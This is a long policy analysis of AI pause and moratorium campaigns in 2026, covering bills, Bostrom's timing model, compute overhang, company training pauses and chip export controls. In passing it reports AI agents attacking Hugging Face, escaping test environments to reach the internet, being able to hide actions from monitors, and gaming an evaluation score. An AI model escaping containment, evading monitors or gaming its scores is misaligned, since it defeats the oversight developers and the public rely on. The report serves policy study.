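The short halts ended when someone worked out how the work might safely resume. The biologists who postponed their experiments in 1974 met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, where they matched precautions to the danger of each kind of experiment. Their own research was on hold, so they had good reason to find a safe way to resume it. American officials resumed funding gain-of-function research once they had a procedure for reviewing it.

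Most of the lasting bans were bearable because people could switch to a substitute, such as another chemical, another crop or another kind of power station. Nobody knows how to prove that a much more capable AI model is safe, so officials might keep extending a temporary halt, as Germany did. But frontier AI has no substitute, so they would also face much stronger pressure to lift the halt.

The nuclear test ban shows how much an exemption can matter. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The 1963 treaty has lasted, but it exempted underground tests. The two superpowers moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before. People had less fallout to fear, but the arms race continued.

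Opponents of modified crops in Europe had an advantage that pause campaigners lack. Each new crop needed official approval, so they only had to stop governments from granting it, and in June 1999 five governments refused to approve any more. The opponents had allies in several of these governments and benefited from public alarm about mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, though neither involved modified crops. The seed company Monsanto spent 5 million dollars on one European advertising campaign and still lost. Pause campaigners have to get a new law passed, because an AI company generally needs no approval to train a model. Data centres are much easier to block because they need permits.

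The table contains only halts that happened, so it cannot show how often campaigns fail. It also does not show that the campaigns caused the halts. A researcher who has joined AI protests tried to estimate how far protest raised the probability of several such outcomes, which is the quantity in brackets in the formula for a campaign's effect. The estimates were 1–15 percentage points for Sweden's decision in the 1960s to give up its nuclear weapons programme, 40–70 for particular British emissions cuts in 2019, 30–50 for Europe's halt to modified crops, and 10–30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out. The researcher spent 70 to 80 hours on modified crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only a few hours on each of the other cases, so most of the figures are educated guesses.

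Two of the cases have separate estimates for national and international policy. In the 1980s the Nuclear Freeze campaign asked for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, which it never got. The researcher credits it with 20–40 points of President Reagan's turn towards arms control and 5–15 points of the treaties that followed. For CFCs, the estimates are that protest added 5–25 points to the chance of national bans and 1–10 to the chance of stricter international rules in 1990. At the midpoints of these ranges, protest contributed about three times as much to the national change as to the international one in both cases.

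Leicht would expect a gap like that, since he thinks campaigning for a pause would mostly produce domestic halts. But in both cases the national change came first and helped bring about the international one. If a domestic halt to AI did the same, it would be less dangerous than he fears. CFCs were an unusually easy case, though. By one estimate, complying with the treaty would have brought the United States about $3.5 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country had joined.

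### What the data-centre bill would do

The findings of the bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026 quote the 2023 open letter on pausing AI training and cite AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders' office, the sponsors presented the bill as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". However, the bill's text (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*) restricts buildings and chips but not training.

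Nobody could start, continue or upgrade an AI data centre. A site would count as one if it trained or ran AI models at scale, or if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need. Military sites would not be exempt.

The freeze has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it:

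- The government reviews AI products before their release, to ensure that they do not threaten workers, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the companies' wealth.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, get no subsidies, create union jobs and need the consent of the communities they affect.

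Only the first condition deals with catastrophe, and it applies to products before release. A company could therefore train a dangerous model in a data centre it already had and keep it for internal use. Leicht predicted that a broad coalition would give up limits on internal development during negotiations, but this bill contained none. A later Congress could also repeal the freeze without meeting any of the conditions, so how long it lasted would depend on who held the majority.

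The export clause is broader than its summaries suggest. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. Taken literally, those laws include the rules on union jobs and electricity bills, so hardly any country would qualify and the clause would cut off allies as well as China. The clause also covers re-exports and transfers within a country. This partly addresses Leicht's objection that foreign developers could gather the chips already abroad, although American officials would struggle to police sales between two foreign companies.

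### How politicians received it

Moderate Democrats rejected the bill at once. Senator Mark Warner called a moratorium "idiocy" on the day of the announcement and said it would give China an edge, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). Fox News reported that Senator John Fetterman called it "China First". Both objected to America stopping alone, and the export clause evidently did not reassure them.

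Support grew slowly at first. The House version had nine co-sponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). A week later, Siegel and Portuondo reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee would vote on data-centre legislation without considering a moratorium (*Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). By August, only two possible 2028 Democratic presidential candidates had backed a pause on data centres (Axios, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

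The bill had more powerful supporters by the autumn. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, had called for a moratorium by October, according to *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece by campaigners in Common Dreams. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that two weeks after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, several of their senior and newly elected representatives held a press conference to urge passage of the bill. Chellie Pingree of Maine, who is in line to chair a spending subcommittee, complained of energy costs, a strained grid and dirty air and water. She did not mention a catastrophe in the remarks the newspaper printed. If she is typical, the bill is gaining votes for the reasons Leicht expected.

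Those votes are still far from enough to override a veto. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if all of them voted for a moratorium, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them.

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September to ban superintelligence comes closer to what pause campaigners want. It would create a federal department to license the development of advanced AI and set prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst violations, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. It is unclear whether moderates will support the stricter bill.

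### What took effect

By the start of December 2026, no American law had halted the training of frontier models. The halts that had taken effect were on construction, and the largest was in Texas. In August the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused grid approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more, and in September he halted their environmental permits. According to *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift* (Lacalle, 2026), an opinion piece against such measures, this put almost a fifth of planned American data-centre capacity at risk of delay. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a formal moratorium until there are new safeguards for residents.

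The Texas pause was about power and permits, not the dangers of AI. Campaigners who want to slow AI might still welcome it, but they would be wrong to count it as a success for AI safety advocacy. The same applies to most local measures. In November, 40 places across ten states voted on data-centre restrictions and approved nearly all of them, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*.

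New York's position is less clear. Common Dreams reported in October that Governor Kathy Hochul had announced a one-year moratorium, but American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) reported in November that legislators were still considering a statewide ban. Both outlets favour restrictions.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the promises in court. Common Dreams dismissed the event as producing only voluntary self-regulation. The Accord does almost nothing to meet the demand for a halt. Its use of outside auditors resembles the second step of Leicht's plan, but he wanted the auditors under tight oversight.

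Congress is considering a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June. It would require independent audits and reports of AI incidents. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The data-centre moratorium bill doesn't cover internal use, so the FRONTIER Act may give pause campaigners more of what they need, even though it never mentions a moratorium.

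Limits on chip exports may come sooner. In November leaders of both parties supported adding them to the annual defence bill, after a scandal over links between the head of the chip maker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese agent. According to Lau and colleagues, one proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Sanders bill would have let China buy chips if it passed comparable laws. The version closer to becoming law does not include that exception, so it gives China no reason to regulate its own AI.

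Advocates who work quietly inside government have gotten more policies enacted, but some did not last. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, parts of the European Union's AI Act, and the staffing of Britain's AI Security Institute. Trump rescinded the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the Act.

### ControlAI in Britain

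ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, has combined the two approaches. It briefs British parliamentarians individually, then asks them to support its position publicly. By December 2025, more than 100 members of both houses had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

This ask was mild enough that people who disagree about a pause could sign it. It also committed them to very little, since a politician can support binding regulation and later vote against any particular version of it. Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence goes much further, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help. ControlAI has obtained public support from politicians, which is a step towards a law, but no law has passed yet.

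### The organised opposition

In August 2025, Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million. It is a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It aimed to help candidates who favour the AI industry's agenda and oppose those who do not. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the industry's funds as a "huge campaign war chest" behind the White House's policy of pressing ahead without limits.

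The industry's allies have also tried to stop states from making their own rules. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down one such attempt, but milder versions are still being proposed. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. Industry money did not keep the Democrats from winning in November, but elections depend on many issues, and donors can also influence the details of a law after the election.

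### Whether radical asks made room or provoked resistance

Elmore expects a demand for a pause to make milder laws look moderate, and some of the evidence fits. A week after the data-centre bill appeared, Leicht wrote that no moderates were offering a gentler version. By July, Warner, who had called the moratorium idiocy, was proposing federal tests of AI models and a bill to make data centres disclose their energy and water use. The day after the November election, the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, suggested making large data centres pay the full cost of their electricity.

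Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads, was unpopular and declared that it had failed. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab nevertheless credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. But the lab sympathises with protest movements, and rising energy prices could also have drawn attention to insulation.

However, most of the rules that became politically possible in America were about electricity and water, and these do little for a movement that wants to prevent a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act is more relevant, but the Republican who wrote it had no need to appease Sanders's supporters. Technology companies have long wanted one national rule in place of many state ones, which may explain the bill just as well as fear of a moratorium does.

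California had also passed a moderate law before anyone in Congress proposed a moratorium. In 2024 the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and be able to shut the models down. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, also by Scott Wiener, which makes developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The stricter bill may well have prepared the way for the milder one, but it proposed safety rules rather than a pause.

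Leicht thinks the moratorium provoked resistance instead, because condemning it became an easy way for moderates to show they were not against technology. Warner and Fetterman condemned it within hours. But Fetterman also objected when Pennsylvania's governor merely restricted data centres, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fetterman rejects data center and AI ‘doomsdaying’ after Shapiro executive order*, so he would probably have opposed milder federal rules even if Sanders had never asked for a freeze. Warner's later proposals suggest that rejecting a moratorium did not stop him from supporting regulation.

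Dates are most useful for ruling out explanations. Leading the Future began in August 2025, two months before the environmental group Food & Water Watch made the first national call for a data-centre moratorium and seven months before the Sanders bill. Neither the call nor the bill can have provoked it, unless its donors anticipated them. The 2023 letter and the bill that Newsom vetoed came earlier and might have provoked it. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 may have won the FRONTIER Act some support, but it cannot explain why Obernolte introduced the bill in June.

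When one event does follow another, the dates are much weaker evidence of whether the first influenced the second. Between March and November 2026, electricity bills rose in many places, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and politicians prepared for an election in which data centres were a major issue. Any of these could have increased both support for a moratorium and interest in mild alternatives. Political interest in AI safety also rises and falls for reasons unconnected with campaigning. It dropped sharply between the British summit of 2023 and the Paris summit of 2025. Whittlestone suggests possible reasons in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, including changes of government, competing priorities and a growing sense of international rivalry. Learning whether the moratorium influenced Warner would require evidence of why he drafted his bills, which is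 the kind of evidence process tracing is meant to find.

Even proof that the moratorium influenced him would not show how much credit or blame belongs to people who fear an AI catastrophe. Food & Water Watch says that most people dismissed its October 2025 call out of hand and that other groups joined within months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Common Dreams reports that more than 500 organisations have now joined. Food & Water Watch is an environmental group, and its campaign might have grown just as fast if AI safety advocates had never asked for a pause.

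## What a pause or slowdown does to the risk

The laws and promises of 2026 slow AI by different means, and some hardly slow it at all. Their effect on risk depends on what people do while they are in force. Safety researchers could use the time well, but a compute overhang could build up, and developers could move their work abroad or into military programmes. Nobody has observed a long halt to frontier AI, so the evidence comes from experiments, calculations, a few short pauses by companies and the American export controls on chips.

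### Safety research with existing models

Belrose argued in 2023 that alignment researchers would learn little during a pause because they would have no stronger models to study. In an Anthropic project from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do alignment research on their own. The project suggests that researchers could make more progress with existing models than Belrose expected.

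The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to remove ten faults, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information, from small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to the small model for about half an hour on one chip, got a score from a separate program and tried again. The agents also read each other's findings as they worked. Chen and colleagues barred them from copying a stronger model's answers and rejected any method that clearly made the small model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

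The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, even on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers had also proposed methods, and the agents overtook the best human proposal after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

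A smaller experiment comes closer to what developers would have to do after a pause. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The early version then scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5's work doesn't account for all of the 65 per cent, because the early version had already received some alignment training.

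If these results hold up, researchers could continue safety research during a pause. They would still have the models that did this work, which cost about 4 dollars an hour each, and companies that could not train new models might have chips to spare for safety experiments.

However, the agents worked only on faults that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that more capable models may have new faults that nobody has written a test for. Other faults may appear only when a model works for days at a time. Experiments on those faults are slow, so alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities. A pause would allow time for slow experiments, but researchers can't study faults that no existing model has, so Belrose's argument still holds for those.

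Automation could also make a pause end badly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that nobody notices. Developers would then resume, wrongly believing they had solved the problem. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. They had code and scores to check, but researchers working on harder questions might not.

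### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's working paper lists the harms of a pause, but it is mainly about how long to delay the launch of superintelligence to give people now alive the most remaining years of life. Whether a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe is a separate question. A pause could lower that risk and still lose more years of life than it saved.

He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they have 1,400, unless it kills everyone, which has probability x. Launching gives them more years on average if

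(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The 40 years is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus its median age of a little over 30. Using 50 years instead would hardly change the answer, giving 96 per cent. The 1,400 years matters much more. It rests on Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence would end ageing and hold everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent (1 − 40/60).

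Developers can also wait for safety to improve. In the next version of the model, the risk from launching falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes. The best wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe if developers launched today and r is the rate at which that risk falls (−ln 0.9 if it falls by 10 per cent a year). The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. For a starting risk of 20 per cent, the formula gives these results:

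| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None |
| 10 per cent | 8 months |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 years |
| 90 per cent | 1.3 years |

When safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little, and when it improves very fast, a long wait is unnecessary.

These waits are probably too short, because the model assumes too many people would die during a brief delay. It gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future. By Bostrom's count, 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. With a death rate of 1 per cent a year, which is closer to what people now alive will face over the next decade, the best wait in the table's second row rises from 8 months to more than 8 years.

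### Why a late pause might help most

Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary over time. Before a highly capable system exists, researchers must work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it as an assistant. He therefore assumes that progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months after that, fast for about another year, and then slower as the easier problems run out. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to reach that capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. In some versions, even accelerating development to reach it sooner is worthwhile.

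That conclusion depends largely on the assumption that safety research goes fastest just after the system is built. The assumption is plausible, and the agents in Anthropic's study show how useful a capable assistant could be. But in the model, the danger comes at launch, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A dangerous system can escape or be stolen while researchers are still studying it. Companies would also have to stop when stopping cost them the most.

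A more basic objection is that the model includes only people now alive. Suppose the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year. With Bostrom's figures, the best plan is to wait almost nine years and then launch with a 32 per cent risk of killing everyone. Waiting one more year would cut the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, but in the model, that benefit is too small to make up for the deaths during that year. Someone who also counted the future generations that extinction would prevent might be willing to wait decades for a reduction like that.

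Bostrom leaves that view for later work, and he argued in 2003 that it can justify very long delays. He considers that old people might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but thinks young people's concern for their parents roughly cancels this out. Many people also want humanity to survive for reasons unrelated to anyone's lifespan. The model is useful for showing what people alive today would lose from a delay, but anyone who thinks extinction is worse than everyone now alive dying should not rely on its launch dates.

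### How large the overhang could be

A pause could also increase the risk when it ends. Suppose developers normally train their best models with 5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and improve their algorithms enough to get 3 times as much out of the same computing power. Together, these increase effective computing power 15-fold in a normal year (5 × 3).

Now suppose nobody trains a frontier model for two years and the stock of chips stays the same, but research on algorithms continues. When training resumes, the algorithms are 9 times as good (3²). In years of normal progress, that jump is worth

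ln 9 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.8

The two-year pause delays AI by 1.2 years, and the other 0.8 years of progress then arrives suddenly, as a 9-fold jump. If chips also accumulate at the normal rate during the pause, developers end it with 25 times as much computing power (5²). The jump is then 225-fold (9 × 25), which is two full years of progress at once. AI ends up about where it would have been without the pause, so the only benefit is what people did with the two years.

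The real jump would probably be somewhere in between. Computing power grows fivefold mainly because companies buy more chips, and the chips themselves improve more slowly. Belrose's figure of a 16-fold improvement in ten years is about 1.7-fold in two years. If companies replaced their old chips with the same number of new ones after the pause, the jump would be about 16-fold (9 × 1.7), or one year of normal progress. But they would probably keep buying chips to serve customers during the pause, and could switch many of those to training afterwards.

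Estimates of the growth rates differ in how certain they are. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing 4- to 5-fold a year. Its researchers also estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year, but the interval runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Assuming that computing power normally grows 5-fold a year, a two-year pause during which no chips accumulate would have these results:

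| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Jump at the end | Years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3-fold | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 0.8 |
| 5.3-fold | 28-fold | 1.0 |

AI may have made these rates out of date. METR found in November 2026 that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If developers could still use AI to improve algorithms during a pause, the jump might be larger than in the table. But developers test new algorithms by training models, so a strict limit on training would slow that research.

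The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a pause that stops only training, but a much weaker one to a pause that also limits chips and research on algorithms. The limit on algorithm research matters more the longer the pause lasts. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year for ten years, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need about two, and nobody could police a ban on runs that small. Algorithms might not improve that fast for that long, but Bostrom also warns that a pause could last until dangerous models can run on ordinary consumer hardware.

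### What happened when companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety. Three more halts followed that summer and autumn.

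| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks in the summer; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Moved resources to safety |
| Anthropic | Some of its riskier training | Several weeks in the summer | Reviewed its security and alignment work |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Blocked internet access and repaired security flaws |
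| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Moved staff to safety and tightened security |

OpenAI's 11-day training pause produced the clearest result. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired them. It could have run the same tests without pausing, but it would have been training its most capable models in an environment they could escape from.

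Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They had found this in a trial review earlier that year. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its main safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had also halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September.

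Anthropic announced its longer delay on 30 November. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It was also revising its training data to improve alignment and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

The company continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei says will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). At the rates used above, research on algorithms alone would make up about two and a half of the six weeks. The staff transfers would reduce that figure, and any chips that arrived in the meantime would raise it.

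Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable. This resembles the late pause in Bostrom's model, because researchers can study a capable system before it contributes to the next one. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, and shorter than the weeks or months in which Bostrom expects the fastest progress on safety.

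Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company's October share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that pacing should be predictable and verifiable across the industry and that companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

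Rivals did not wait during OpenAI's 11-day pause; Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. But releases are weak evidence of a pause's effect, because companies finish most of the training beforehand. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while its next model was on hold.

The companies chose when to stop, reported the results themselves and resumed within weeks. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop voluntarily and find real security flaws while it is stopped. They were too short to create a large overhang or drive work abroad, and nobody can say how the companies' models would have turned out without a pause. There is better evidence that the pauses improved security than that they improved alignment.

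### Work that moves abroad or into the military

A national halt would last longer, and computing can move abroad quickly, as bitcoin mining did after China banned it in 2021. Like AI, bitcoin mining depends on buildings full of specialised chips. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 44 per cent in May to zero in July. Global mining power roughly halved but recovered by the end of the year, as miners moved machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. By January 2022 China again had about a fifth of the world's mining, much of it hidden.

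Frontier AI would be harder to move because it needs scarce staff, very large power supplies and chips that the American government can stop from leaving the country. But a pause could shift leadership abroad even if no company moved. If American developers stopped for two years and a Chinese company six to twelve months behind kept its pace, that company would end up at least a year ahead. Its progress might slow once it had no American models to learn from, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

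An unverified ban on AI could lead a country to sign it and then expand a secret military programme, as the Soviet Union did after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. That treaty provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and was run partly under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

Frontier training is easier to find than a weapons laboratory because it uses so much power and so many chips. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. He thinks a verified agreement covering all new frontier systems might avoid the shift of AI development into the military that a national pause with a security exemption encourages. Better algorithms, which also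 add to the overhang, would gradually make the inspectors' job harder.

### Export controls as a slowdown already in force

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though it has tightened and relaxed the rules several times. The aim is to slow one competitor while the others continue. Supporters hope the controls will give American companies a long enough lead that they can use some of it to work on safety.

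Estimates of that lead are fairly consistent. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If computing power and algorithms together improve at the normal rate of 15-fold a year, a seven-month gap is equivalent to about a fivefold difference.

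We can't tell from the lag how much the controls achieved. Without the controls, Chinese companies might still have trailed, or they might have caught up. They had bought many chips before the rules took effect, and some slightly weaker chips remained legal until late 2023. They can also learn from published research and the answers of American models, which shortens the lag however few chips they have.

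Both critics and supporters of the chip export controls cite the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released a model that rivalled one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, using chips designed to comply with the export rules. Critics concluded that the shortage of chips had led Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the controls a failure that had spurred Chinese competitors, though Nvidia loses sales because of them. Supporters reply that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said his company's main problem was the chip embargo, not money. Amodei argued at the time that DeepSeek's savings were consistent with the usual rate of improvement in algorithms. He also has an interest, since the controls hold back his competitors.

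Liang's complaint is the more convincing evidence about the short term, because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of the American rules. Efficient algorithms also help most when a company has plenty of chips to run them on, and American companies can copy the ones DeepSeek publishes. In the longer term the critics may be right. China was already subsidising its chip industry years before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from it. If China became self-sufficient in chips, the controls would stop working, and inspectors enforcing a treaty could no longer track most advanced chips through a few foreign suppliers.

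Even successful controls reduce the risk only if the leader uses its lead for safety. If American companies use their lead to get further ahead, China has more reason to hurry, and neither side becomes more careful. Anthropic's six-week delay equals 12 to 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead, and it did not bind other American companies.

The forecaster Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research, but as slowly as they could without falling behind.

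That plan limits the damage from a failed negotiation, provided the government would resume in time. Amodei expects to make AI safe without stopping. If he is right, the present lead might be long enough for the safety work. If that work takes as long as Lifland expects, export controls are unlikely to provide enough time, and an American pause would help mainly by making an agreement with China more likely.

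## How to test a particular policy ask

Suppose a campaign group wants an American pause only as part of an agreement with China. It asks Congress to pass a law that directs the president to negotiate a treaty and halts frontier training once the treaty takes effect. Nobody can test directly whether campaigning for this law lowers the risk of a catastrophe, but the group can test some of the steps between the campaign and that outcome. It can also decide beforehand which results would make it stop campaigning.

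### Deciding in advance what counts as harm

Before starting the campaign, the group should write down its exact ask, what it expects to happen without the campaign, and what result at each step would count as harm. People who have spent a year on a campaign can find a reason to call almost any result a success.

A campaign group should estimate the probability that its policy would pass without the campaign. If outside forecasters give Congress a 40 per cent chance of passing the FRONTIER Act without the campaign, the group can't claim full credit when the Act passes. If they later lower that figure to 20 per cent because of the campaign, the group should count the fall as damage.

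| Step | What to measure | Example of a result that counts as harm |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Support in each party for a halt and for milder AI safety laws | Support for milder laws falls by 2 points |
| Politics | Legislators' public positions | Legislators who backed safety audits withdraw their support |
| Enactment | The clauses in each draft of the bill | The halt no longer depends on a treaty |
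| Risk | Where frontier training takes place, and what safety researchers achieve | More training than forecast moves abroad or into military projects |

Each step needs more than one measure. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a research digest from the American education campaign 50CAN, reports that negative framing can shift public opinion but also reduces collective action. A group that measured only opinion would miss the drop in collective action. Stein-Perlman adds that an intermediate goal such as a treaty is often better treated as a matter of degree, even though it sounds like a yes-or-no matter. Congress may take years to vote on a treaty bill, but the group can count the bill's co-sponsors and surviving clauses every month.

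### Assessing the bill that would pass

Next, someone experienced in drafting laws should write the version that Congress would probably pass, using earlier halts as a guide. The 1963 test ban exempted underground tests, and the Sanders data-centre bill restricts buildings and chips but not training. A realistic version of the treaty law might therefore halt training by private companies at once, exempt the military, leave out internal use of existing models, and merely encourage the president to seek a treaty.

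Critics of a pause should compare this draft with no law, without seeing the ideal version. A single draft gives its writer too much influence, so a supporter and a critic could each write one, and both sides could estimate how likely each draft is. If supporters also consider the most likely draft worse than no law, the group should change its ask or commit to opposing the bill if it takes that form. Leicht warns that by then it may be too late to stop the bill.

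The drafts are also forecasts. When a real bill appears, the group can compare the bill's clauses with those in the drafts and see whether it was too hopeful about what would survive.

### Experiments on legislators

Besides the wording of a message, campaigners can randomise which districts they advertise in or the order in which they brief legislators, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison group. A random order has little downside if the campaigners plan to brief everyone anyway, although they may have to leave a few party leaders out of the randomisation because they can't keep them waiting.

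Political scientists have run experiments of this kind on other issues. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico in the summer of 2008 about the governor's spending proposals. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

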